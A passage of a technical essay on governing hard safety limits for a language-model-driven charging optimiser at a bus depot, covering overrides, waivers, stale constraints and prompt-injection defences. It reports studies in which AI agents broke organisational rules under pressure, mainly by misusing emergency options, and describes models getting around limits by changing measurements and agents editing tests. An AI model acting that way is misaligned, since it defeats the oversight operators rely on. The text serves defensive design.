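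Neither stating the rules more prominently nor asking GPT-4o to review its own plan reduced its drop. A design that kept urgent messages and failed attempts away from the planning model reduced the drop from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. Both models are now old. A depot can copy this design with little work by having ordinary code handle infeasible problems, instead of returning the error to the model with a reminder of the buses' departure time.

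*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations whose rules appeared in internal documents. Without special encouragement, the models broke these rules in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the instructions told them to finish the job and the software sent them back to work each time they stopped. Under this treatment, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations, since in 98.3% of them the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool.

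Many tasks included an emergency option, such as a way to send a payment without the usual approval. Staff could use it only under conditions set out in the documents, which never applied. This option was the most common route in a sample of 178 violations that occurred only with the extra encouragement, accounting for 52 of them. An override at the depot is the same kind of option, which is another reason to keep the command that starts one out of the language model's tools, even if its conditions are clear in the manual. The model should also be told in its instructions that reporting an infeasible request counts as finishing the job.

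The depot can test its own model for this weakness. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that rewrites ordinary requests with four kinds of pressure: orders from senior people, deadlines, emotional appeals and vague wording. The pressure rises in steps from a neutral request to several paragraphs that combine a command, a deadline and a personal plea. At the depot, each version of the 850 kW request should produce the same objective and the same two task constraints. If the slow minimum grows when the request mentions an angry mayor, the model is letting pressure change what it sends to the solver.

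### The waivers before Challenger

People also relax limits when a schedule depends on doing so. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

A 1977 NASA rule required a backup for most systems on the shuttle. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall centre accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, so the joint no longer met the rule. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA processed a waiver outside its formal control board, although the board's representatives signed it. A headquarters official gave final approval on 28 March 1983, and the next shuttle flew on 4 April. Interviews with two NASA managers indicated that the waiver was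 meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this. Several documents still described the joint as having a backup long afterwards.

In July 1985, NASA found damage to a second O-ring, and Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed a constraint on all further launches. He then regularly waived it himself. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted six waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight. The two most senior levels of the launch review did not know about the constraint, the reason for it, or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission found no mention of the problem in the readiness review for that flight.

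A formal waiver procedure alone would not have prevented this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the most controversial rule violations before the accident, but concluded that these actions had been "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The depot's rules therefore have to make repeated overrides difficult as well as orderly. The independent authority proposed after the Columbia accident would have taken the waiver decisions away from Mulloy, but someone would still have had to notice that there were six waivers.

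### Changing the measure instead of the limit

In 2012 JPMorgan eased a risk limit by changing how it calculated the risk, without having to raise the limit itself. The bank's Chief Investment Office had a limit on *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and exceeded it in January. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the office's figure by about half, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report. This put the office back within its limit while its positions kept growing, and the bank lost more than $6 billion on them that year. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model's spreadsheet mistakenly divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average, which halved the result.

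If a new method gives r times the old figure, a limit of b on the new figure permits b/r on the old one, so halving the measured figure has the same effect as doubling the limit. At the depot, an r of 0.8 would raise A's 800 kW limit to 1000 kW as measured by the old method, although the constraint, its hash and its version number would stay the same.

This can happen without anyone tampering with a meter. An engineer might replace the highest load in any minute with the average over an hour, because the average is less noisy. The optimiser could then run the chargers at 1000 kW for half an hour and 600 kW for the other half and still report 800 kW. Recalibrating a sensor or assuming a better power factor can have a similar effect. The model that rewrote the patients' laboratory values also got around its constraint by changing the measurements.

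Measurement methods therefore need change control too. The quantity map should state how the depot measures each quantity, including the sensor, its calibration and the averaging time. When someone proposes a new method, the release software should search for a physical plan that passes under the new method and fails under the old. The half-hour at 1000 kW is such a plan, so the change loosens the constraint and needs approval from A's owner and the independent approver. The new method may well be more accurate, in which case the proposer should be able to show this with measurements, and the owner may adjust the limit at the same time.

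### Granting an override

A depot will sometimes need to exceed a limit for good reasons, and refusing every request would only move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that a road closure delays 14 buses and the depot wants the missing 50 kW for six hours. The request could contain the following, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Constraint and size | TX1-LOAD, from 800 to 850 kW |
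| Reason | Road closure; 14 buses returned three hours late |
| Alternative | Cut slow charging by 50 kW, which leaves two buses short |
| Evidence | The manufacturer permits 850 kW for six hours with the room at 30 °C |
| Approvers | The head of electrical safety and the independent approver, by name |
| Start and end | Saturday 22:00 to Sunday 04:00 |
| Earlier overrides | One in the past 90 days |

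As with any loosening of a constraint, the independent approver must come from outside the management chain responsible for late buses. A named person should sign, because with a shared account called "duty manager", reviewers couldn't tell afterwards whom to ask about the decision.

An override should relax the constraint by the smallest amount that makes the problem feasible, which the slack calculation has already found. It must never switch the constraint off, because the optimiser would then take 250 kW when the buses need 50 kW, as the table of repairs shows.

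Ordinary code has to end the override, so that nobody needs to remember to do it. The end time must apply to the hours a plan covers as well as to the moment the solver calculates it. Otherwise a plan made at 03:55 for the next hour would keep the transformer at 850 kW until 04:55. To extend an override, the operator submits a new request, which adds to the count.

Each month the depot should publish how many times each constraint was overridden, the total hours the overrides lasted, and the size of the largest one. Headquarters should receive these figures directly, since the officials who approved Challenger's launch relied on their subordinates to tell them about waivers.

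Repeated overrides suggest that the limit, the timetable or the equipment is wrong. Once a constraint has been overridden three times, or for a total of 24 hours, within 90 days, the software should accept no more overrides until the constraint's owner has reviewed it and recorded a decision. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the rule should count hours as well as overrides because one long override can do as much harm as several short ones. NASA flew the first three shuttle missions under the 1985 launch constraint within 67 days. A rule like this would have forced a review before the fourth, about three months before the accident, though the reviewers might still have let the flights continue.

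EU Regulation 2017/589 sets out a similar procedure for firms that trade by algorithm, whose software must block orders that exceed preset limits. A firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. This is close to what the depot needs, because each permission applies to a single case and involves someone other than the trader. However, a bad trade can cost a great deal in seconds, whereas heat damages insulation gradually, so the depot also has to track the total.

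Power markets offer a precedent for disclosing how constraints can be relaxed. The organisations that run regional markets in the United States use optimisers to schedule power stations, and many let the software exceed a transmission limit at a price, called a penalty factor. In Order 844 (2018), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission required them to publish these factors in their tariffs, together with any procedure for changing them temporarily. They must also tell market participants about a temporary change as soon as practicable.

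These are soft constraints, so the order is not a reason to make A soft. But it shows that changes to a penalty need as much control as changes to a limit. A penalty keeps the load within a limit only if the penalty exceeds the constraint's shadow price. A's shadow price is 2 pence, so a penalty of 1 penny cannot prevent an overload. Lowering the penalty from 3 pence to 1 therefore loosens the constraint, even though the limit is still 800. A new objective can also loosen the constraint by raising the shadow price above the penalty.

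### Workarounds

Strict limits can push people and agents into evading them. Jiang and Tang list rigid rules among the sources of pressure, because an agent that cannot act in time may come to treat breaking a rule as sensible flexibility. At the depot, a driver could start charging a bus by hand, without the optimiser, or an engineer could register a charger under the wrong transformer. Either would be worse than an open override, because the depot would carry the same load without its operators knowing.

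The objection is a good argument for a quick override procedure, at least for people. If an answer takes three days, staff will learn not to ask. Overrides approved in advance help with predictable cases, and an approver on call at night can deal with some of the others. The objection is a weaker argument for giving agents more freedom, because in the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents broke rules most often by using the emergency option. The agents had no way to ask for permission, so the tests don't show how many would have asked. At the depot, ordinary code can report the conflict to the operator, who can then decide whether to request an override.

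The depot can also look for workarounds directly by comparing the real load, shown by a meter on TX1, with the total the gate has sent to the chargers. If the meter regularly reads 860 kW when the commands add up to 800 kW, someone is charging buses outside the system or the quantity map is wrong. The first person to investigate should ask the night staff which limit they found unworkable.

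## Reviewing constraints for new tasks and retiring stale ones

Approvers see only the changes that somebody requests. Nobody requests a change when a limit is missing, and often nobody does when a limit has become wrong, so the depot has to look for both. A *coverage gap* is a hazard that a new task makes possible and no fixed constraint limits. A *stale constraint* is a fixed constraint whose reason, number or scope no longer matches the system it governs.

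With a language model in front of the solver, a manager can start a new task by typing "sell power back to the grid between five and seven". The quantity map should therefore give the permitted range of each quantity as well as its meaning. At the depot, x runs from 0 to 500 and y from 0 to 600. Within those ranges, the solver can't sell power and can at most switch every charger off. Someone has to widen the ranges before the task can work, and a request to do so should trigger a review.

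### The review for a new task

Suppose the depot installs equipment that lets buses feed power back, so that x can fall to −500 and y to −600. The review has five steps:

1. List the quantities that the task can now move.
2. Recheck the assumptions in each constraint's record.
3. For each hazard, find the largest value that the new feasible set allows.
4. Add a constraint wherever that value is too high.
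5. Run the task in log-only mode.

The list of hazards should come from the wiring diagram, because a list drawn from the existing constraints contains only hazards somebody has already thought of. Power through the transformer can now reverse. The charge in a bus's battery can fall overnight, when before it could only rise. Power can also pass from one group of chargers to the other. If the slow chargers feed back 500 kW while the fast ones draw 500 kW, the transformer carries no power, but the wiring between the two groups carries 500 kW. No existing constraint covers this flow because it used to be impossible.

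In the second step, the engineer finds the assumption "buses only draw power" in A's record. The new task violates it, so A needs review even though nobody has proposed changing its formula. D's record may contain nothing about the direction of the current, in which case its owner has to work out whether the cable heats as much when the current reverses. It does, because the heat depends on the size of the current, not its direction.

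All four constraints accept the plan x = −500, y = −600, since each sets only an upper limit and all four left sides are negative. The third step therefore has to look at the size of each flow in both directions:

| Hazard | Quantity | Largest value when charging | Largest value when feeding back | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer overload | x + y | 800 | 1100 | 800 |
| Fast charger overload | x | 500 | 500 | 500 |
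| Slow charger overload | y | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Cable heating | x + 2y | 1400 | 1700 | 1600 |

Reverse flow through the transformer could reach 1100 kW, 37.5% above its 800 kW limit. The constraints also have a gap in their coverage of the cable, which is easy to miss because D has never excluded a plan.

Within the first hour, the solver would return a plan that exploits these gaps. If the grid pays 5 pence per kilowatt-hour, the model extracts "maximise −5x − 5y", and the best plan is x = −500, y = −600, worth 5500 pence. The gate would also pass this plan, because its total of −1100 is less than 800. The containment test classifies the wider ranges as a loosening, but it doesn't identify which hazards lack a limit.

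Some hazards build up over several hours. A bus that feeds back 50 kW for four hours loses 200 kWh, which may leave it unable to run its morning route even though each hourly plan looked harmless. For such hazards, the engineer has to maximise over a whole night.

In the fourth step, the depot adds −(x + y) ≤ 800 and −(x + 2y) ≤ 1600. The first reduces the value of the best plan to 4000 pence. It also limits the reverse flow in the cable to 1400, so the second, like D, excludes nothing for now. The depot also needs a minimum battery charge and possibly a limit on the flow between the two groups of chargers. Each number needs its own source, because the grid company may permit only 500 kW of reverse flow even if the transformer can carry 800 kW.

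The new limits and the wider ranges must go out in one release. If the ranges went out a week before the limits, the transformer would have no protection from reverse flow during that week. The combined release still loosens the present set of constraints, so both the owner and the independent approver have to agree to it.

Log-only mode can then reveal practical faults that the calculation misses, such as a meter that reports reverse flow as zero. The trial should include evenings with high prices, when the optimiser will propose selling the most power. The software has to enforce the new limits before the first bus feeds power back.

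### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after its designers had reused equipment from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement and ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4.

One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number had stayed small enough on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, and after about 37 seconds the number no longer fitted. The backup unit shut down, and the active one did the same within a fraction of a second. The main computer then treated the active unit's error data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

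Engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against a trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the decision.

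A review like the depot's would have listed horizontal velocity among the quantities that could now go higher. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. Engineers had intended to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992. The board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, much like the assumptions in A's record.

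The depot could fail in the same way as Ariane. A safe formula can become unsafe without being edited if a new task takes its inputs outside the range its author had in mind. The comparison has limits, because Ariane's fault was a number that overflowed in navigation software, not a missing constraint in an optimiser, and a single accident can't show how often reused assumptions fail.

### Constraints drafted by a language model

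A language model may identify a hazard the engineers have missed. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write three to five safety constraints before each task, such as a ban on deleting protected files. The software added these to the task's instructions. It then generated several candidate actions, combined and altered them, and chose one, or stopped if all of them broke the constraints.

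In simulated tasks with tools, the share of unsafe runs fell from 31.69% to 6.99% with GPT-3.5 and from 33.10% to 6.29% with Llama 3.1 405B. The drafted constraints brought GPT-3.5's share down to 7.09% without the search over candidates, so they probably account for most of the effect. But the evidence is weak because the models are old, GPT-4 judged which runs were unsafe, and the result for GPT-4 with the full method is given as 6.99% in one place and 0.69% in another.

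The results also depended on which model drafted the constraints. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more attention, the tweets became more toxic in 55.69% of runs without drafted constraints, 52.38% with constraints from Qwen2.5-72B, and 36.36% with constraints from Llama 3.1 405B. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness because constraints from every drafting model helped, but Qwen's lowered the rate by only about 3 points, compared with about 19 for Llama's.

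Suppose the depot's model drafts three constraints for feeding power back: every bus must keep at least 30% of its charge, no bus may feed back while the transformer room is above 40 °C, and the total fed back may not exceed 1000 kW. The first two may be useful, but the third is wrong. If ordinary code adds all three to the fixed constraints, the mistake has no effect, because −(x + y) ≤ 800 still applies. If the model could replace that fixed constraint with its own, the transformer could carry 1000 kW in reverse.

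A model may add constraints but may not edit or delete fixed ones. This ensures that the constraints it drafts, like task constraints, can only narrow the solver's search.

Even adding a constraint can rule out a safe option, so ordinary code should test each draft against the list of things that must stay possible and reject any that fail. The model also has to write its drafts as formulas using the map's quantities. Wan and colleagues write their constraints as sentences in a prompt, which a model can ignore, as Weng and colleagues' ranking of constraints implies.

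The constraints the model drafts last for one task, and it may write a different list next time. The 30% minimum is therefore unreliable unless an engineer has made it a fixed constraint with a record and an owner. The drafts are probably most useful as extra suggestions for the first step of the review.

### Three kinds of stale constraint

| Kind | Depot example | How the depot might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
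| Too loose | A is still 800, although the bus washer takes 60 kW from the same transformer | Measurements on the transformer |
| Too tight | A still allows for a room at 40 °C, although new fans keep it at 25 °C | A high shadow price, frequent overrides and complaints |
| About something that no longer exists | A limit on charger F3, which the depot has scrapped | Comparison with the list of equipment |

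Staff will usually complain about limits that are too tight, so the depot should spend most of its searching time on those that are too loose.

Keeping constraints on scrapped equipment makes the other constraints harder to review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards on the space shuttle. In 4,222 cases, failure of the part could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of these waivers, or over 1,160, unreviewed for ten years.

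Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that a two-year review cut the total number of shuttle waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands had concerned parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. Much of the reduction was paperwork, so it did not make the shuttle 90% safer, but managers could now see which waivers mattered. NASA had also purged its waivers after the Challenger accident, and the number had grown again, so an occasional clear-out cannot replace regular review.

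A constraint, like a waiver, can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. At the depot, an old limit on F3 could cause trouble if someone reused the name for a new charger with a different rating.

The routine that failed on Ariane 5 also did nothing useful after liftoff. Its job was to align the measuring units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for some 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the designers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to run no software function during flight unless the flight needs it.

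This recommendation applies more strongly to running code than to an inequality, because a leftover script that reads F3's sensor can crash or send bad data. The depot should remove such a script promptly, but it has time to find out why a leftover inequality exists, since an inequality can only forbid plans.

### Review dates and measurements

When a review date passes, the software should alert the constraint's owner, and later headquarters, but leave the constraint in force. If the software deleted constraint A on its review date, a missed review could allow the next plan to put 1050 kW on the transformer. Overrides can end automatically because their expiry restores a tighter limit.

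Alerts are easy to ignore, as NASA's unreviewed waivers suggest. The depot can make an overdue review harder to ignore by refusing overrides of the constraint and suspending any increases approved in advance until the review is done. The plan that lets A rise to 850 on cold nights is worth 100 pence an hour, so the people who want that money would have a reason to complete the review.

Even a punctual review can miss a change for a long time. If the depot connected the bus washer the day after A's annual review, the limit would be wrong for a year. Where possible, each assumption should therefore have a measurement that tests it continuously:

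| Assumption in A's record | Measurement | Example of a failure | What A should then be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power factor at least 0.95 | Power meter on TX1 | It falls to 0.90 | 1000 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 765 kW |
| No other load on TX1 | Transformer load minus total charger load | The bus washer adds 60 kW | 807.5 − 60 = 747.5 kW |
| Buses only draw power | Direction of flow at each charger | A bus feeds power back | Unchanged, but A needs a limit in the other direction |

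If a measurement shows that A is too high, the software can lower it at once and tell the owner. If a measurement suggests that A could be higher, the software should only send a message, because raising A loosens the constraint and needs the normal approval. Some assumptions, such as the condition of the transformer's insulation, are hard to check with a sensor and may need an inspection. The review date should then follow the inspection.

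### Old limits on infusion pumps

Correcting a limit in the central record doesn't help until the equipment that enforces the limit receives the update. Hospitals have measured this delay in smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. Each pump stores a *drug library* of dose limits and sounds an alert if a nurse enters a dose outside them.

*Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) examined two years of alerts from 49 US hospitals that used the same brand of pump. The hospitals belonged to 12 health systems, and in 11 of them some pumps kept using an old library after it had been replaced. Median delays in those systems ranged from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days. The researchers measured each delay up to the last alert from the old library, so these figures describe the slowest pumps rather than typical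 ones.

In *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of slow library updates at three hospitals, whose health system released 25 updates in two years. Each update took at least 6 days to reach half the pumps and at least 15 to reach 80%. In every hospital, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps with outdated libraries. The researchers put the resulting false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27% in the three hospitals.

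Hsu and colleagues also found two cases in which an old library failed to give an alert that the new one would have given. One involved propofol, an anaesthetic, and the other potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in an overdose. Neither patient was harmed, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*. Old limits that were too tight were noticeable because they set off false alerts, but the researchers had to search the logs to find the two that were too loose.

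Purdue Engineering's *Article on infusion pump stakeholders published in AJHP* describes a survey of pump users at five health systems, in which only 18% of respondents knew that a pump could be switched on and still have an old library. Although 53.3% agreed that the update process was effective, fewer than 10% knew its steps.

Better procedures help. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes how Parkview Health, a US hospital group, tests each library in a training system and then typically updates 75% of its pumps within 72 hours. Staff search for the rest, some of which are in storage rooms or ambulances. But Olson and Bouchard (2024), in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process*, report that their medical centre still had difficulty updating every pump promptly, despite several improvements.

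A single depot should do better than a hospital, because its gate is one computer with a permanent connection, while a hospital has many pumps that move around. The hospital is a closer comparison for a company that has many depots or keeps a copy of the limits inside each charger. Comparing hashes won't always catch outdated constraints, because a site that has lost its connection may have an old constraint set, an old copy in the gate and an old list of approved releases, all matching.

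Each site should report daily which version of the constraints it is using, and the company should track the site that is slowest to update, not the average. A site that cannot confirm its version within a day can switch to a low limit prepared in advance. This matters most after the company tightens a limit, because a site that misses an update loosening a limit stays under the stricter one.

### Limits that follow live data

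Some limits depend on conditions that change every hour, so any fixed number will be wrong part of the time. A power line, for example, can carry more in cold air than in hot. Operators have usually given each line a fixed rating based on cautious assumptions about the weather. In December 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 881, which requires *ambient-adjusted ratings*, which follow the air temperature, for near-term use of US power lines. Each rating applies for at most an hour, according to FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings*.

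Wright & Talisman's *FERC Orders Transmission Providers to Implement Ambient-Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings* (2021) explains that a fixed rating can understate what a line can carry, which leads to interruptions and higher charges, or overstate it. The same rating can be too low in January and too high in July. FERC had warned in its earlier proposal that overstated ratings could cause reliability and safety problems.

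Replacing the fixed ratings has taken years. Energy Central's *PJM is now using ambient-adjusted transmission ratings* reports that grid operators missed the July 2025 deadline, and that PJM, in the eastern United States, became the first to use the new ratings throughout its system on 4 March 2026. Others expect to follow later in 2026, and some may need until 2028. The new ratings can raise a line's capacity by up to 40%. That figure won't apply to the depot, because an oil-filled transformer cools differently from a bare wire in the wind.

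The depot could compute A in the same way. The earlier calculations used a heat factor of 0.85 at 40 °C and 0.90 at 25 °C. A straight line through these two points gives, for a room temperature T:

limit in kW = 1000 × (0.90 − (T − 25)/300) × 0.95

| Temperature reading | Computed limit |
| --- | --- |
| 50 °C | 776 kW |
| 40 °C | 807.5 kW |
| 25 °C | 855 kW |
| 10 °C | 902.5 kW |
| −40 °C, from a broken sensor | 1061 kW |

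On an exceptionally hot day, the formula protects the transformer better than a fixed 800 kW. But a drop from 40 °C to 10 °C loosens A by 95 kW without a change request, a signature or a new version number, and a broken sensor loosens it by far more.

As with a plan approved in advance, approving the formula means approving the highest limit it can produce. For the containment test, the software should treat T as another variable and let it take any value the sensor can report. With no cap, the test gives a limit of 1061 kW or more. If the formula includes a cap of 850 kW, the test gives 850 kW, and the approvers can decide whether the transformer can handle that load.

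The software should also reject readings that are more than an hour old or physically implausible, and use a fixed, cautious limit instead. It should store the reading and the computed limit with each plan, because the version number alone is no longer enough to establish what A was. Anyone who can alter the temperature reading can alter A, so the data feed is part of the change path.

### Why "never binding" is not a reason to retire

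D looks like an easy constraint to retire, because A and C already keep x + 2y to at most 1400, whatever the objective.

This is stronger evidence than a log in which a constraint never binds. C doesn't bind in a normal month either, but one request for more slow charging could make it bind. No request can make D bind unless the limit in A or C changes.

Suppose the depot deletes D in March. In September it installs a larger transformer and, with a sound calculation and both signatures, raises A to 1050. The usual objective, 3x + 2y, now gives x = 500, y = 550. At that point x + 2y is exactly 1600, the cable's limit, so the engineers see no problem in their tests.

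In December the prices change, and slow charging earns 3 pence while fast charging earns 2. The model correctly extracts "maximise 2x + 3y". Since 2x + 3y = 2(x + y) + y ≤ 2 × 1050 + 600 = 2700, the best plan is x = 450, y = 600, which reaches that value. But x + 2y is now 1650, 50 more than the cable can take.

With D still in force, the solver would have kept x = 500 and y = 550, worth 2650 pence. That is the maximum under D, because 2x + 3y = (x + y) + (x + 2y) ≤ 1050 + 1600 = 2650. Keeping D would have cost nothing until December and 50 pence an hour after that.

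Each decision looked reasonable at the time. Deleting D permitted no new plan, the new transformer could carry 1050 kW, and a new objective needs no approval. The containment test in September would not have drawn attention to the cable either, because its comparison set no longer included D.

### A checklist for retirement

A constraint is ready for retirement when its hazard has gone, or when another constraint deliberately covers the same hazard. The depot can check this as follows:

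| Question | Answer for D |
| --- | --- |
| Does anyone know why the constraint exists? | Yes, to prevent the cable from overheating |
| Has the hazard gone? | No, the same cable is in use |
| Could the equipment exceed the limit if no other fixed constraint applied? | Yes, the chargers can reach 500 + 2 × 600 = 1700 |
| Does another constraint cover the hazard on purpose? | No, A and C do so by coincidence |
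| Does anything rely on it, such as another constraint, a fallback set or an increase approved in advance? | Yes, any large increase in A |
| Have the owner and the independent approver agreed? | They should refuse, given the other answers |

If nobody knows why a constraint exists, it should stay until someone finds out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy's reactor programme as a good example because it documents the history of the reasoning behind every technical requirement. If whoever wrote the constraint has left and the records are gone, the owner can work out the limit from the equipment, as she would for a new constraint.

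The third question leaves out the other fixed constraints because they may change later. Suppose the depot replaces the cable with one that can carry 1750 kW. The chargers can draw at most 1700 kW, so the depot can retire D, whatever happens to A. The depot should note in the retirement record that this depends on the number of chargers. Two more 50 kW fast chargers would raise the maximum to 1800 kW, and the depot would need D again, with a limit of 1750 kW.

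After a constraint is retired, the software can keep its formula in log-only mode for a year and alert the former owner if a plan exceeds the old limit. If the depot had done this for D, the former owner would have received an alert in the first hour of the December prices.

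## Keeping changes out of reach of text the model reads

The approvals and reviews protect the constraint set only if every change has to go through them. Outsiders write some of the tickets and notices that the depot's language model reads, and one of these could contain a planted instruction. The depot therefore needs to prevent anything that has read untrusted text from writing to the constraint set at any point in the change path.

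*Untrusted text* is any text the model reads that someone outside the approval process could have written or altered. A ticket counts even if an honest mechanic wrote it, because the software can't verify that. The manager's request counts too, since she may have pasted part of it from a supplier's e-mail.

### Biba's integrity model

The rule follows from work by the computer scientist Kenneth Biba, who in 1977 described several ways to protect important data on military computers from improper changes. Each process (a running program) and each file has an integrity level, which indicates how far others can rely on it. In the *low-water-mark* version, a process drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read. If L(s) is the level of process s and L(o) the level of file o, there are two rules:

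1. When s reads o, L(s) becomes min(L(s), L(o)).
2. s may write to o only if L(o) ≤ L(s).

Suppose the constraint set has level 1 and a ticket has level 0. When the model reads the ticket, its level drops to 0 and it can no longer write to the constraint set. It can still write a summary, but only to a file at level 0. A script that reads the summary also drops to level 0. If information passes from one file to another through any number of programs, the second file's level is no higher than the first's, so nothing in the ticket can reach the constraint set.

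Biba's strict version gives each process a fixed level and forbids it to read anything at a lower level. The depot could get the same protection by fixing the model's level at 0, but the low-water mark is more convenient for a coding agent that on some days reads only trusted files. A third version lets a process read anything without lowering its level. That suits programs known to check their inputs, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will do so.

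Recent work on agents again uses the low-water mark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lowers a model's privilege to that of whatever source it reads. Like the depot's rule, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) bars a model whose level has dropped from authorising an action that needs high integrity. The whole model's level has to drop, even if it seems to have ignored the ticket, because a monitor can see what an agent reads and does but not how one led to the other (*Kairos*, 2026).

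Restarting the model restores its trust level only if nothing carries over from the earlier session. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a note made after reading a ticket is as untrusted as the ticket. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives each derived note the lowest authority among its inputs. It also aims to ensure that restoring a saved state doesn't bring back withdrawn permissions.

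Applied strictly, Biba's rules would also stop the depot from charging any buses, because every plan depends on text the model has read. The depot can make an exception for plans because the gate checks each one against constraints that the text could not influence. No such check exists for changes to the constraints, so people have to make that exception. In ClawMMU only the owner may raise the authority of data, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties. The two people who approve any loosening of the depot's constraints meet both conditions.

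### Six points of influence

| Point on the change path | How text could have influence | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write access | The model's account can edit a limit, or call a tool that does | Separate accounts and credentials |
| Code repositories | A coding agent alters a limit or a test while fixing something else | A separate repository that agents can read but not change |
| Drafted change requests | A draft repeats a number or an argument from a ticket | Drafts can only add or tighten, and a named person checks each number |
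| Summaries for approvers | A summary leaves out what a change would permit | A screen computed from the two versions |
| Quantity map | A new definition changes what "800" limits | The map belongs to the same signed release |
| Data feeds | A false reading raises a limit | A cap inside the signed release |

**Write access.** The model, the solver, the gate and the release software each need their own account, and only the release software's account can write to the constraint store. The model may read the constraints, because reading more trusted data does not lower its level, and it can then explain to a manager why a request failed. The solver also drops to level 0 because it reads the objective, so it may not write to the store either.

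People's accounts also need protection from text that a model reads. Suppose the head of electrical safety uses an assistant that reads her e-mail and works under her login. The release software can't distinguish the assistant's actions from hers, so a message in her inbox could influence an approval. The assistant should have its own account, and an approval should require her to touch a physical device.

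In Kairos, any place an agent writes to takes on the labels of everything the agent has read. By that standard, a shared repository becomes untrusted as soon as an agent that has read a ticket edits it. The release software must therefore not run tests or scripts from the shared repository. Otherwise, an agent that cannot change A's limit could still change the test that rejects 500 + 301 kW. If an agent suggests a useful fix to the release software, an engineer reviews it line by line and submits it under her own name.

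The model's draft change requests go into a separate queue that the release software doesn't read. If the model drafts a request for the constraint y ≤ 250, the person who submits it has to find the source of the 250, such as a rating plate, because copying the number from the draft would put untrusted text into a trusted form.

The model sometimes has to add definitions that are not in the signed quantity map, for example when it splits x into x1 and x2. It should write them in a temporary file for that run. Ordinary code then checks that x1 and x2 add up to the x in the signed map, and that the new definitions assign every charger exactly once. The gate ignores the temporary file and uses its own signed list of charger addresses.

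**Data feeds.** The temperature sensors that set A should connect to the control software directly, so that their readings don't pass through the model. A feed that outsiders could alter, such as a weather website, should only be able to lower a limit:

limit in force = min(limit from the signed release, limit from the feed)

Every permitted plan then satisfies the signed limit, whatever number the website supplies. A false reading could still stop the buses from charging, so the software should alert the operator if the feed lowers A below the 500 kW the buses need.

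### Signed releases

Separate accounts may fail if an administrator makes a mistake or an intruder takes over a server. A *digital signature* lets the solver check independently that a release was approved. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but producing it without the private key is infeasible.

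At the depot, a loosening would go through these steps:

1. The release software combines the constraint set, the quantity map, the version number and any end dates into one release, and calculates its hash.
2. The owner and the independent approver each sign the hash with a private key stored on her own hardware device.
3. Before loading the release, the solver checks both signatures against its list of public keys. The gate does the same with its own copy of the list.
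4. If a signature is missing or wrong, the solver keeps the last set it accepted and alerts the operator.

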